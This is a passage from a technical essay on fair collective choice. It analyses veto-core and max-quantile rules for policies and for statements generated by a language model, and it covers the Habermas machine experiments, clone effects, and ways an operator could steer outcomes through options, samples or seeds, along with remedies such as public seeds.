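In the single-warehouse example, the search starts at q = 1/2, which requires returns of −0.224 for the neighbours and −0.388 for the owner, and a policy can achieve both. At q = 3/4 the requirements are −0.158 and −0.25, and no policy meets them. Further trials fail at 5/8 and 9/16, succeed at 17/32, and converge on 6/11, about 0.545. The winning policy always inspects a faulty warehouse and inspects a sound one 19% of the time. Inspecting only when the warehouse is faulty has a higher Borda score but leaves the neighbours with a quantile of 3/8.

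The rule tolerates estimation error well. If every estimated F_i is within η of the truth, the lowest quantile of the resulting policy is at most 2η plus the search tolerance below the best possible. With 10 agents and 500,000 uniformly drawn policies, η is below 0.003 with 99% probability. The error is additive, so this bound is less reassuring when the agents largely agree, because policies that suit all of them may have quantiles too close to 1 to distinguish with this sample.

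The max-quantile rule ignores how many agents share a view. Suppose that in the triangle 98 agents want a, one wants b and one wants c. The rule chooses the even mix, which gives everyone a quantile of 5/9. The 98 agents all prefer the remaining 4/9 of the triangle to the even mix. They need to prefer only slightly more than 2% of it to block a policy, so the even mix is outside the veto core. Every policy in the core plays a at least 86% of the time. The max-quantile rule therefore suits cases where each agent has an equal claim regardless of numbers, such as when the agents are organisations or communities rather than individuals.

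### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared the max-quantile rule with five others in their warehouse simulation. At each step, an uninspected warehouse has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 of moving from normal to risky, or from risky to incident. An inspection returns the warehouse to normal but carries a one-point penalty. Each agent cares about some of the warehouses and loses between 100 and 250 points for each incident there, multiplied by a random factor specific to that agent. One scenario had 10 agents, each with a random set of warehouses, and the other had five agents with one warehouse each.

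To estimate F_i, they fitted a generalised logistic function, a flexible S-shaped curve, to each agent's returns from the 500,000 random policies. They then rescaled the returns under each rule's chosen policy so that each agent's worst possible return was 0 and its best was 1. The table shows averages over 10 random instances. A lower Gini index is better, as is a higher Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the agents' returns).

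| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum return | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Highest sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.8-approval | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0.9-approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

With 10 agents, the max-quantile rule was clearly the most equal, since its lead over Borda in the Gini index was several times the standard errors. Its Nash welfare was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. With five agents, the two rules were practically indistinguishable.

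The comparison with the rules in the first two rows is less informative because those rules used raw returns, while both measures use rescaled returns. The random scales gave some agents far more weight in the raw returns. The simulation did not include versions of the two rules that rescale the returns first. It also did not include the proportional veto core, so it provides no direct evidence about how slicing performs on policies.

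The fitted curves may also matter more than the sample. The occupancy polytope has 1,215 dimensions, and the returns of random policies usually cluster tightly in spaces that large, so the rules probably chose policies that are better for most agents than any in the sample. If so, the quantiles of the chosen policies come from extending the fitted curves into the tail. Alamdari and colleagues do not report these quantiles or test the fit in the tail. In the scenario with five similar agents, even badly wrong curves would lead to a fair outcome if they were wrong in the same way for every agent.

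### Two ways to draw a random policy

Alamdari and colleagues do not explain how they drew the random policies. The definition of a quantile requires points drawn uniformly from the occupancy polytope, but drawing random action probabilities in each state is much easier. The two methods agree when actions don't affect later states, as in the 243-state system with random transitions. They may differ in the warehouse simulation, where actions do affect later states because an inspection changes the condition of a warehouse.

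The running time suggests, but doesn't prove, that Alamdari and colleagues drew action probabilities. Sampling took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes, or at most 0.29 seconds per policy. Computing an agent's return for a point in the polytope takes microseconds, because the return is a weighted sum of 1,458 numbers. Starting from action probabilities takes longer, because one must first calculate how often the system visits each of the 243 states. But a random walk through the polytope could also explain the running time.

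The choice of distribution over policies can change which policy wins. In the single-warehouse example, the max-quantile policy inspects a sound warehouse 19% of the time if quantiles are computed over the polytope, and 37% if they are computed over policies with random action probabilities. Random action probabilities produce relatively few policies under which the warehouse is often faulty, so the neighbours' quantile for any given policy is lower and the rule selects a policy with more inspections. Both versions treat the agents alike and ignore the scale of their rewards, but the 1/e guarantee applies only to the polytope version.

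### What the running times show

After the sampling, the max-quantile rule needs only a short series of linear programs, so its running time of less than ten minutes on a 32-core server agrees with the theory. The simulation shows that the rule is practical when the operator has an explicit model with a few hundred states. The reported standard errors measure variation across the 10 instances, not the error from sampling, and no test used smaller samples or different seeds.

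A larger system with ten warehouses would have 59,049 states and about 650,000 state-action pairs. Even if the time per policy grew only in proportion to the number of states, drawing and evaluating 500,000 policies would take about 20 days instead of two hours. But a smaller sample would often do. About 38,000 uniformly drawn policies are enough to estimate the quantiles of 10 agents to within one percentage point with 99% probability, regardless of the system's size.

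## Choosing a common statement from a language model's unlimited supply

The slicing algorithm needs a polytope, and texts don't form one. When a group wants a single statement of its shared position, the options are all the paragraphs that a language model could write. These can't be listed and have no volume, but the operator can sample as many as the budget allows. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces volume with probability. The size of a set of statements is the probability that the model's next statement belongs to it, and a voter's quantile for a statement is the probability that the voter doesn't prefer the next statement to it.

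### The Habermas machine

The motivating example is the Habermas machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model turns the opinions into candidate group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule uses these predictions to pick a winner.

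The machine runs four simulated elections, each with 16 candidate statements, and the members themselves rank the four winners. They then criticise the top-ranked statement, the machine writes revised versions, and the members vote again. Participants preferred the machine's statement to that of a non-professional human mediator 56% of the time.

The simulated and real elections both use the Schulze rule, which compares every pair of options by counting how many voters prefer each. If A beats B and B beats C, the rule also counts that chain as an indirect win for A over C, as strong as its weaker link. The winner is an option whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

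In a five-person version of the meeting-time example, three members rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. The Schulze rule picks a, because a majority prefers it to each alternative, although two of the five rank it last. The veto core again contains only b.

Minority opinions did influence the machine's statements. They made up 29% of a divided group on average, and Tessler and colleagues estimated from the wording that they had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. Chooi and colleagues object that these are averages over many groups and don't guarantee influence to any particular minority. The result also depends on which candidate statements the model writes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that the original system excluded exact repeats but had no other mechanism for making the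 candidates diverse.

### Vetoes measured by probability

The ε-veto core, the set of statements that no group blocks, carries over from policies to texts if probability takes the place of volume. A group T of the n voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

P(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε,

where P(S) is the probability that the generator's next statement is in S. With ε = 0.1, a group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same 81% of the generator's output to it.

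For policies, ε had to be below 1/n, but here it can be much larger. The larger it is, the larger the groups it leaves unprotected. A group whose share of the voters is ε or less can't block anything, because it would need a set with a probability above 1. With ε = 0.1, this applies to any group of up to 10% of the voters.

Setting ε to zero would protect every group, but the core could then be empty. Suppose there are infinitely many statements, the i-th has probability 2⁻ⁱ, and every voter prefers later statements to earlier ones. All the voters together block each statement in favour of the next. With ε = 0.1, the core contains every statement from the fourth onwards, because the statements after the fourth have a total probability of 1/16, which is less than ε.

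The critical ε of a statement is the smallest ε for which it is in the core. It equals the largest value of |T|/n + P(S) − 1 over all groups T and sets S such that every member of T prefers every statement in S to the given one, or zero if no such value is positive. In the five-person example, if the three statements are equally likely, b has a critical ε of 0. Statement a has a critical ε of 2/5 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/15, because two of the five voters prefer both other statements to it. Statement c has a critical ε of 1/3, because all five voters prefer b to c.

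### Striking out statements until one remains

Chooi and colleagues find a member of the ε-veto core as follows:

1. Draw τ statements from the generator.
2. Pick a voter at random, ask which of the remaining statements they like least, and remove it.
3. Repeat step 2 with a new random voter each time until one statement is left.

They prove that this statement is in the ε-veto core with probability at least 1−δ if

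τ = (8/ε²) · ln[ (32/(ε²δ)) · ln(32/(ε²δ)) ].

The number of samples is therefore Õ(1/ε²). It doesn't depend on the number of voters or the generator, so a town needs as many samples as a country. In a small population, the same people will be sampled several times.

The first half of the proof shows that the surviving statement is in the exact veto core of the sample, which considers only the sampled statements and the voters who took a turn. The reasoning is the same as for slicing, except that each voter removes one statement instead of a share of the polytope.

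The second half of the proof shows that the sample represents the population well enough. If a statement is outside the ε-veto core, at least one group T and one set S block it, and the sample only has to contain roughly the right shares of that T and that S. The proof therefore needs only one pair for each sampled statement. This matters because there are exponentially many possible groups, and no sample of this size could represent all of them accurately.

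With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 10,800 statements. For any one pair, the chance that either share comes out more than 2.5 percentage points too low is at most 3 in a million. Summed over 10,800 statements, this bound is about 3%, which is below δ.

### Producing a good statement and recognising it

Far fewer samples are enough to produce a good statement. Chooi and colleagues show, by an argument like the one behind slicing, that the ε-veto core always has probability at least ε. The chance that none of m samples is in the core is therefore at most (1−ε)ᵐ, so ln(1/δ)/ε samples include a member with probability at least 1−δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 30 samples. The Habermas machine's 16 candidates would include a member of the 0.1-core of their generator at least 81% of the time, but the Schulze rule might not pick it.

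Recognising a member takes on the order of 1/ε² samples in the worst case. Suppose the generator only ever writes two texts, and half the voters prefer each. If the first text has a probability slightly above 1/2 + ε, its supporters block the second, so only the first is in the core. If the probabilities are the other way round, only the second is. A handful of samples will usually contain both texts, but the operator has to find out which is more common, and that is like detecting a slight bias in a coin. A similar example, with two equally likely texts and a narrow majority for one of them, shows that about as many questions to voters are necessary. (Chooi and colleagues use a lead of exactly ε in both examples, which isn't enough for either side to block, but any slightly larger lead repairs the proofs.)

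As ε shrinks, the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, apart from logarithms, but they can be far apart for a given ε. If the two texts have probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39, about 53 samples are enough to identify the more common one with 95% confidence, while the formula gives 10,800. If the probabilities are 0.511 and 0.489, which correspond to ε = 0.01, it takes about 5,600 samples.

Part of the gap comes from a loose step in the proof, which allows the two sampling errors to add up to only half of ε. Allowing a total of nearly ε reduces the requirement at ε = 0.1 to about 2,300 statements.

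The burden on voters is heavier than the number of samples suggests. The first voter would have to find the statement they like least out of 10,800. Voters can do this by comparing two statements at a time and keeping the one they like less, but the whole procedure then takes about 58 million comparisons, or 160,000 hours at ten seconds each. Even with 2,300 statements, it takes 2.7 million comparisons. Choosing the pairs more cleverly wouldn't help in the worst case, because Chooi and colleagues prove that finding a member of the exact core with n voters and n+1 statements can require n(n+1)/2 comparisons, which is as many as this method uses.

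A model that predicts preferences could answer most of these questions. Chooi and colleagues estimate that each comparison by a simulated voter would use 500 tokens (word fragments) at about $0.25 per million, so 58 million comparisons would cost roughly $7,300. The guarantee would then apply to the predicted preferences, which may differ from the real ones.

For a group as small as the Habermas machine's, the system can predict the rankings of all five members instead of sampling voters. The only sampling error is then in the statements, and by the same argument, 480 of them are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Scoring each statement once for each member takes 2,400 predictions, which is 30 times as many as in one of the machine's simulated elections but still easy to run.

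### Auditing a statement with a minimum cut

For a finite list of equally likely statements, Chooi and colleagues can compute critical ε exactly, without checking all 2ⁿ groups. They extend the network-flow method that Ianovski and Kondratev use to test whether a candidate is in the core.

Take n voters, m statements and a statement x to check. Say that a voter conflicts with another statement if the voter prefers x to it. Give each voter a weight of m and each statement other than x a weight of n. Then remove voters and statements until no conflicts remain, keeping the total weight removed, K, as small as possible. All the remaining voters prefer all the remaining statements to x, so together they make the strongest case against it. The total weight at the start was 2nm − n, and the critical ε is

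(2nm − n − K)/(nm) − 1.

To find K, the algorithm builds a network of pipes. A pipe of capacity m runs from a source to each voter, and one of capacity n runs from each statement to a drain. Each conflict adds a pipe of unlimited capacity from the voter to the statement. K is the smallest total capacity whose removal stops all flow from the source to the drain. A minimum cut never includes an unlimited pipe, so for each conflict it removes either the voter or the statement by cutting the pipe that connects it to the source or drain. Standard algorithms find this cut in polynomial time.

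In the five-person example, three voters prefer a to both other statements, and the other two have no conflicts. Removing the three voters has a total weight of 3 × 3 = 9, and removing the two statements has a total weight of 2 × 5 = 10. So K is 9, and the critical ε of a is (30 − 5 − 9)/15 − 1 = 1/15, as before. The cut also identifies the blocking group, which is the two voters who remain, and the statements they prefer, b and c.

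An operator could use this method to audit a statement from any source, including a committee or a language model. The audit requires each voter to choose between the statement and each item on the list, but not to rank the whole list. With 100 statements on the list, each voter makes 100 comparisons.

The audit needs a fresh sample, because the statement that survives the striking procedure always has a critical ε of zero on the sample used to select it. If the true critical ε is above 0.1, a fresh sample of 740 voters and 740 statements has at least a 95% chance of revealing a blocking group. The audit can also raise false alarms, because the calculation picks out the most damaging group in the sample, and some groups look damaging by chance. The sample's critical ε is therefore on average at least as high as the true one.

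### Voting rules with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules on six US policy questions, using 815 adult personas from a published set. Each persona had characteristics such as occupation, religion and political views. For each electorate, the language model GPT-5-mini played 100 of these personas. It wrote one statement as each persona, then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. It built each ranking by repeatedly choosing the ten best and ten worst remaining statements. Asking for the whole ranking at once often produced a default order, such as the order in which the statements appeared.

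The researchers gave each rule only 20 random voters' rankings of 20 random statements, then computed the winner's critical ε for all 100 voters and 100 statements. They ran about 40 such elections per topic. They tested Veto by Consumption, Ianovski and Kondratev's rule in which all voters veto at the same time, instead of the striking procedure. Both always pick a member of the sample's core. The table gives the mean critical ε, where lower is better.

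| Topic | Veto by Consumption | Borda | Schulze | Instant runoff | Plurality | Random statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0108 | 0.0203 | 0.0865 | 0.0609 |
| Electoral College | 0.0000 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 | 0.0233 | 0.0460 | 0.0108 |
| Healthcare | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0063 | 0.0158 | 0.0082 |
| Policing | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0133 | 0.0268 | 0.0103 |
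| Environment | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.0086 | 0.0142 | 0.0108 |
| Trust in elections | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0128 | 0.0072 |

Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. With 20 voters and 20 statements, a statement can win with only a few first-place votes, which don't measure how many people dislike it.

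Veto by Consumption did far better than the theory guarantees, since the formula gives no guarantee for samples of 20, even with ε = 1. But most of these statements were easy to accept. Every persona had instructions to write a "bridging statement" and look for common ground. On every topic except abortion, between 71% and 74% of random statements were in the exact core of the full electorate. In Ianovski and Kondratev's simulations, the figure is 73% when 100 voters rank 100 candidates completely at random. Most of the differences between Veto by Consumption, Borda and Schulze on these topics are therefore too small to matter much.

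The rules differed more on abortion, especially in the worst elections. The 99th percentile of critical ε was 0.016 for Veto by Consumption, 0.143 for both Borda and Schulze, and 0.334 for plurality. A value of 0.143 could mean that 40% of voters all preferred the same 74% of the statements to the winner.

The standard rules came out in the same order on real rankings from four sources, including the Eurovision Song Contest, Polish local elections and the Habermas machine's participants. Each rule used all the votes in those tests, so the results support that order but not the use of small samples.

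Many statements can have a critical ε of zero, and the core does not distinguish among them. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score.

### Letting a language model write the compromise

An operator could skip the vote and ask a language model to write a statement that everybody can accept. Chooi and colleagues tried this with different amounts of information about the voters. They also repeated the test with electorates consisting only of conservative or only of progressive personas. These are the mean critical ε values for abortion:

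| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters | Progressive voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by Consumption | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Model sees only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 | 0.019 |
| Model sees 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 | 0.010 |
| Model sees 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.006 |
| Model sees 20 voters' personas | 0.003 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| Random statement from outside the list | 0.070 | 0.136 | 0.221 |

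The model's statements were much better than random ones for mixed and progressive voters, but worse than random for conservative voters unless the model was given the personas. Chooi and colleagues had predicted such a failure, reasoning that developers train language models to suit the general population. The compromise a model writes by default can be far from what a particular group would accept, and giving the model 20 of the group's own statements was not enough to correct this.

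Results on the other topics varied more. When given only the topic, the model also did worse than random for conservative voters on the environment (0.084 against 0.015 for random choice) and on trust in elections (0.022 against 0.014). It did clearly better than random on the Electoral College, healthcare and policing. Veto by Consumption stayed at or below 0.002 for both one-sided electorates on all six topics.

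Giving the model more information didn't always help. When it had to choose one of the 100 existing statements for mixed voters instead of writing its own, its mean critical ε on abortion was 0.001. Adding 20 voters' rankings of those statements raised this to 0.059, about the same as for a random choice. The model apparently couldn't reliably aggregate 20 long rankings, which a voting rule does exactly.

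GPT-5-mini simulated all these voters and also wrote the statements on the list. If it misrepresents what conservatives think about abortion, both the statements and the rankings will contain that distortion. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the methods handle a given set of rankings than about which statements real conservatives would accept.

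## What the operator controls: options, samples, seeds and ties

The veto core protects a group only relative to a distribution over the options, and the operator chooses that distribution. For texts, this means picking a language model and a prompt, and for policies, it means defining the system's states and actions. The operator also draws the samples, sets the random seed and breaks ties. Each of these choices can change the outcome even if no agent misreports its preferences.

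### Listing one action several times

Suppose there is one state with two actions, a and b. One agent wants a and the other wants b. If a policy plays a with probability t, its quantile is t for the first agent and 1−t for the second. The max-quantile rule, which maximises the lowest quantile, therefore selects the policy that plays each action half the time.

Now the operator lists b as k separate actions with identical effects. The agents want the same things as before, but the polytope has k dimensions instead of one, and most random policies spread their probability over several versions of b. The share of policies that play a with probability t or more is (1−t)ᵏ. The first agent's quantile is therefore 1−(1−t)ᵏ, and the second agent's is (1−t)ᵏ. The two are equal when (1−t)ᵏ = 1/2, so the rule plays a with probability

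t = 1 − 2^(−1/k).

| Times the operator lists b | Share of a under the max-quantile rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

These quantiles are exact, so a larger sample would not help. The operator can also cause this problem without bad intentions. One designer might list "refuse" as a single action, while another lists a polite refusal, a curt refusal and a refusal with a referral.

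Under Borda count, with 62 agents for a and 38 for b, the winner always plays a, however often the operator lists b. But adding actions that nobody wants does change the result. In the earlier example, where 99 agents want a, one wants b and nobody wants the other eight actions, the Borda winner plays a 64% of the time. It would always play a with no unwanted actions, 99% of the time with one, and 51% of the time with 98.

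How the operator describes the states also affects the outcome. Suppose two agents want a and one wants b. With one state and two actions, the veto core shrinks, as ε goes to zero, to the policy that plays a two thirds of the time. If the operator also records which of 243 equally common forms each request takes, nearly all random policies play a about half the time overall, as in the earlier 243-state system. Although no agent cares about the form, the policies in the core now play a only 51% of the time, because that is enough to beat two thirds of all policies.

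The operator can undo exact duplication by merging actions that have the same effects and earn the same reward from every agent. Near-duplicates are harder because someone has to decide whether a small difference, such as one agent's slight preference for polite refusals, is large enough to count.

Another possible remedy, which Alamdari and colleagues do not consider, is to draw uniformly from the achievable combinations of returns (one return per agent) instead of from the policies. Duplicating an action or splitting a state leaves the set of combinations unchanged, and doubling an agent's rewards only stretches it in one direction, which doesn't affect any quantile. The set is also convex, so Grünbaum's inequality still guarantees everyone a quantile of 1/e. But each agent's quantiles would depend on the other agents' rewards, so a policy's quantile could change for everyone when an agent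 with new preferences joins.

### Clones, or how often an option appears

Voting theorists have long studied the same problem for finite lists of options. Options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a, so a wins under plurality. If a clone of a is added and takes 34 of the 62 first-place votes, b wins with 38.

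Borda count has the opposite weakness, because clones can help the option they copy. If everyone ranks a clone of b just below b, a gets 124 points and b gets 138. With strict rankings, b earns a point from every voter for each clone below it, so enough clones can overturn a majority of any size as long as at least one voter prefers b. But agents who compare policies are indifferent between copies of an action, so b earns no such points from them.

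Tideman proposed in 1987 that removing a clone should never change the result, except that another clone may replace a winning one. Instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule all meet this condition, called clone-proofness. According to Chooi and colleagues, the designers of the Habermas machine chose the Schulze rule for this reason. Chooi and colleagues think clone-proofness is the wrong goal for finding common ground.

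They imagine a language model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. The operator samples 99 neutral statements and one insulting one, and voters consider the neutral ones interchangeable. A clone-proof rule treats the 99 as a single option, so the insult wins if 51% of voters prefer it. Under the veto core, the other 49% can block any statement if they all prefer more than 51% of the model's output to it. They can therefore block the insult, because they prefer 99% of the output to it.

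This protection depends on the prompt, however. Suppose a different prompt makes the model write the insult 60% of the time. The 51% can then block every neutral statement, because to block a statement they only have to prefer slightly more than 49% of the output to it. The minority prefers just 40% of the output to the insult, which is too little to block it, so the same votes produce the opposite result. The Schulze rule would choose the insult under both prompts, so this change doesn't affect it, but it doesn't protect the minority either.

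Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the distribution acceptable. They suggest using a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, or a model trained to be neutral. In their experiments, the model writes as the voters themselves, which gives the operator less freedom, although the operator still writes the instructions.

Clone-proofness also covers only exact clones, which every voter ranks next to each other. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two options are to being clones by the share of voters who rank them apart. With four or more options, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule can all lose their protection against clones, however small that share is.

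An operator can sometimes change the winner by deciding whether to remove a near-duplicate option, and which one. In one of Delemazure's constructions, 99% of 1,300 voters rank a and b next to each other. Under the Schulze rule, a wins when all four options are on the list, c wins if the operator removes b as a near-duplicate, and d wins if the operator removes a instead.

Such cases seem uncommon. If some option beats each of the others in a majority vote, it still wins under Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule after the operator removes any other option. Delemazure also examined Scottish local elections, figure-skating scores and 2,581 sets of rankings from the Habermas machine's participants. The closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result, especially under clone-proof rules. Near-duplicate answers raise a similar problem when developers train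 reward models.

### A coin toss at the threshold

Sampling can also change the result even when the description of the options is fixed. In an example with one state and two actions, 51 of 100 agents want a and 49 want b. Under α-approval with α = 1/2, an agent approves a policy that plays its preferred action at least half the time. All 100 agents approve the even mix of a and b, so it wins.

In a larger system, the operator would have to estimate the required returns. Suppose the operator does so here, using an independent sample of 500,000 random policies for each group. A typical error is then 0.0007, so the estimates might be 0.5006 for a and 0.5001 for b. These add up to more than 1, so no policy meets both. The rule then satisfies the larger group, and the tie-break in favour of the highest total return selects "always a".

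Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so their sum exceeds 1 in about half of all runs. Sampling more policies shrinks the errors but doesn't lower that rate, because any positive error in the sum rules out a compromise. The share of *a* therefore jumps at random between about 50% and 100%.

Using the same sample for both groups removes the problem. If a policy plays *a* more often than the sample median for *a*, it plays *b* less often than the sample median for *b*. The two estimated requirements therefore never add up to more than 1, and some policy always meets both.

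Sharing a sample doesn't always work. In the three-action triangle with three agents who each want a different action, the even mix has quantile 5/9 for everyone, and no policy does better for all three. Every random policy plays either one or two of the actions less than a third of the time, and two thirds of policies play two of them that rarely. The three estimated quantiles of the even mix therefore add up to 1 plus the share of sampled policies that play two actions less than a third of the time. In about half of all samples this share is below 2/3, so at least one agent's estimate is below 5/9. If α is exactly 5/9, that agent won't approve the even mix. A slight adjustment to the policy raises one agent's estimate but lowers another's, so the operator will usually find no policy that all three approve.

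The exact rule causes the jump, and sampling error only affects which side of it the outcome falls on. In the example with 100 agents, exact computation gives a compromise at α = 0.49 and "always a" at α = 0.51. A sample of 500,000 would practically never give the wrong answer at either threshold. An operator who knows the agents' rewards before setting α could therefore choose the outcome without changing the sample.

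Accepting policies whose estimated quantile is within 0.003 of α would protect the even mix, but it would also move the jump slightly. The max-quantile rule has no jump in this example. Sampling error typically shifts the share of a by about 0.05 percentage points, and more samples do reduce this shift.

### Rules that respond gradually

Jumps also matter when the operator samples people. If the public is evenly divided, each side will have a majority in about half of all surveys of 1,001 people, and a rule that gives the majority everything will give it to whichever side has more people in the sample.

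Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three*, study how far an outcome must move when one voter leaves. They treat voters and candidates as points in an unknown space, where voters prefer candidates closer to them. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio between the average distance to its winner and the average distance to the best candidate. Sensitivity is the average distance the outcome moves when one voter leaves, divided by the average distance to the best candidate.

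The worst-case sensitivity of every deterministic rule with finite distortion stays above a fixed constant, however many voters there are. With two candidates, such a rule must elect the one all the voters prefer, because they might all be located exactly at that candidate's position, and electing the other would then make the distortion infinite. So if voters switch one at a time from unanimous support for one candidate to unanimous support for the other, at some point a single voter's switch must change the winner.

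A lottery can change more gradually. Sakaue and colleagues consider every list of K candidates, for a fixed K, and give each list a weight that falls exponentially with its worst-case cost. They draw a list according to these weights, then draw a candidate from it. Removing one of n voters changes the cost of each good list by an amount of order 1/n, so the weights of the good lists change little. With m candidates, the sensitivity is at most of order (log m + 1)/n, and no rule with finite distortion can do better than order 1/n. This proves that smooth rules exist but doesn't provide a computationally efficient one. The result also covers missing voters and a finite set of candidates, not errors in estimated volumes.

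*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses "stable" in a different sense, for lotteries that are equilibria of a game. A defender draws k candidates from a lottery, an attacker names one more, and a random voter picks a favourite among the k+1. In a stable k-lottery, the attacker's candidate wins with probability at most 1/(k+1).

Stability in this sense doesn't prevent jumps. With two candidates and k = 1, the lottery always picks the majority's favourite, so the result reverses completely when support for a falls from 51% to 49%. With k = 2, the definition implies that a wins with probability 3p−1 when a share p of the voters prefers it and p is between 1/3 and 2/3, so the same change in support lowers a's chance only from 53% to 47%.

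Cai and colleagues define a candidate's rank for a voter as the probability that the voter prefers it to a draw from the rule's own lottery, so the operator doesn't have to supply a distribution over the options. Listing a candidate twice only divides its probability between the two entries, because they already treat each candidate as a continuum of copies with ties broken at random. But the list must be finite, and the operator still decides which policies or statements are on it.

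Some steepness is unavoidable if a rule must represent groups in proportion to their size. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (2025) proves this for committees with an example. For ten seats and 1,000 voters, the example has eleven candidates with 90 supporters each, and no voter supports more than one. At least one candidate has at most a 10/11 chance of a seat. If that candidate gains ten supporters, its supporters make up a tenth of the electorate, and a proportional rule must elect it. Those ten voters together raise its chance by at least 9 percentage points, so at least one of them raises it by 0.9 points or more.

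### Choosing the seed

An operator who can rerun a random procedure in private can repeat it until it gives the result they prefer. In the example with independent samples, each run has a one in two chance of giving "always a", so the chance of getting it at least once in ten runs is 99.9%. An outsider who repeated any of these runs with the same seed would find nothing wrong.

Rerunning also undermines guarantees about single runs. For example, the striking procedure of Chooi and colleagues may miss the ε-veto core with probability up to δ. If δ is 0.05 and each run fails with that probability, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 runs fails, and the operator could then publish a failed run.

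Committing to a seed in advance prevents this only if the operator doesn't yet know the votes. Otherwise the operator can try many seeds first and commit to the best. A safer order has three steps:

1. The operator publishes the options, the agents' preferences, the code, the sample sizes and the tie-breaking rule.
2. Somebody draws the seed in public, by a method that the operator can't influence.
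3. The operator runs the procedure once, and anyone can repeat it.

If the seed came before the first step, the operator could try harmless-looking changes, such as reordering the options, until the seed gave the desired result. If a language model writes the options, an operator who generates them in private before the first step could also discard unwelcome batches, so this stage needs its own public seed or an independent party to run the model.

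Reruns can give different results even when the operator is honest. If one part of a program uses an extra random number, every later part receives different ones. *Stability is Stable* (2023) avoids this by reserving a separate portion of the random string for each part and using the same portions in every run.

A public seed doesn't stop an operator from collecting a new sample of people or policies when the first gives an unwelcome answer. Replicable algorithms make resampling less useful. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) calls an algorithm ρ-replicable if two runs using the same internal randomness, on independent samples from the same distribution, give the same output with probability at least 1−ρ. In practice, according to *Replicable Clustering* (2023), the runs can share this randomness by using the same random seed.

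An algorithm in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* (2026) computes an estimate from its sample, then goes through a public sequence of random points and accepts the first one within a fixed distance of the estimate. Two runs with nearby estimates usually accept the same point. They disagree only if the first point within that distance of either estimate is farther than that from the other.

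The operator could treat an approval threshold in a similar way. In the example with 100 agents, a public draw could set α between 0.475 and 0.525, and every run would use that value. With 500,000 policies per group, two runs differ by about 0.0006 on average in their estimates of the highest quantile that both groups can have. They reach different outcomes only if α lies between the two estimates, which happens about 1% of the time. When α is drawn this way, a larger sample lowers that rate.

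The jump remains, because about half of the possible thresholds lead to a compromise and the other half to "always a". The operator now gains little by drawing a new sample but could gain as much as before by choosing the seed, so a replicable algorithm still needs a public seed.

*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) shows that two runs can produce close estimates of a mean without shared randomness, but that a general form of learning from examples requires it. A quantile is the mean of a yes-or-no variable, so two operators with different seeds can agree closely on how highly an agent ranks a given policy. They may still disagree on the winner if a small difference in these estimates can change the voting rule's result.

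### Drawing the result in public

Organisers of citizens' assemblies, who select a panel from a pool of volunteers, have a practical way to make a random choice visible. As *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains, some groups volunteer much more readily than others, so a simple lottery would give an unrepresentative panel. Organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age and gender, and an algorithm finds a lottery over the panels that meet them, giving volunteers chances as equal as the quotas allow. But if the final draw happens inside a computer, observers can't tell whether a particular volunteer had any chance.

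Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, propose publishing 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, and picking one by drawing its three digits from lottery machines. Volunteers can work out their chances by counting the panels that include them. Organisers in Michigan used a lottery of this kind in 2020. The published list has to approximate the fairest lottery, because that lottery may use probabilities that aren't multiples of 1/1,000. In 11 real cases, Flanigan and colleagues found lists that matched the fairest chances almost exactly.

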